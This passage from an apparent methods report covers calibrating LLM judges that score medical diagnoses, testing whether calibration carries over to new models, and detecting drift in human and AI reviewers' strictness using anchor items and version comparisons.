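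Using three judges was no safer than using one, as the jury's severe error rate was 4.2%, slightly higher than o3's 3.2%. At least one model made a severe error on eight diagnoses, and a majority did on five of those. Calibration can't fix the causes of some of these errors. In one case, the physicians knew that a stroke patient was young, which affected the treatment, but the jury's instructions left out the patient's age. In another, the panel was wrong because it overlooked a tuberculosis diagnosis that was on the list.

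The 4.2% applies to the jury before calibration. Calibration raises the safety scores by almost a point on average, which makes both dangerous and harmless diagnoses look safer. A developer who planned to use the calibrated scores to trigger alarms would have to recount the severe errors.

To test whether the calibration carries over to new cases, the researchers split the 330 diagnoses into five parts, fitted the curves to four parts and tested them on the fifth, and did this five times. The curves barely changed, which shows that they work for other diagnoses from the same study, with the same hospitals, physicians and instructions.

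The study then applied the curves to 3,034 further diagnoses, including many from models that were not in the calibration sample, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Physicians had scored only 30 of these diagnoses, all made by ward doctors and already in the calibration sample, so nobody has checked the calibration on the newer models' diagnoses. A developer could check it by having physicians score a random sample of the newer models' diagnoses.

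### How to monitor drift

A reviewer's strictness can change after the team has estimated it. In the physicians' examination, some examiners' strictness probably changed over a year or more. Strictness may change less over shorter periods. In the 2021 study of shared videos, examiners who marked videos online were no less accurate at the end of three weeks.

To detect drift, a team can keep adding anchors with reference ratings to each reviewer's ordinary work. With the residual variance of 1.33 from the worked example and 20 new anchors in each period, the 95% margin of error for a change in strictness is about 0.7 points. If the team reused the same 20 anchors, the reviewer might remember them, but the margin would fall to about 0.4 points because only occasion variation would add error to the comparison.

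Drift within a single session requires a different comparison, since the later cases may be more serious. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* uses data in which half the examiners saw videos A and B early and C and D late, while the others saw them in the opposite order. Each video had both early and late scores, so the effect of order could be separated from the quality of the performances.

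An AI judge's strictness can change suddenly when a provider updates the model. In Sunkavalli's study, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by 133 points, and all five version changes he tested shifted strictness. Because he used the models through a hosted service, he couldn't tell whether the model or the software running it caused each shift.

A developer can detect such a shift by having the old and new versions score the same anchors. Comparing scores on 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Developers should have the old version score the anchors before an update arrives, because it may not be available afterward. One of Sunkavalli's 12 judges became unavailable partway through the study.
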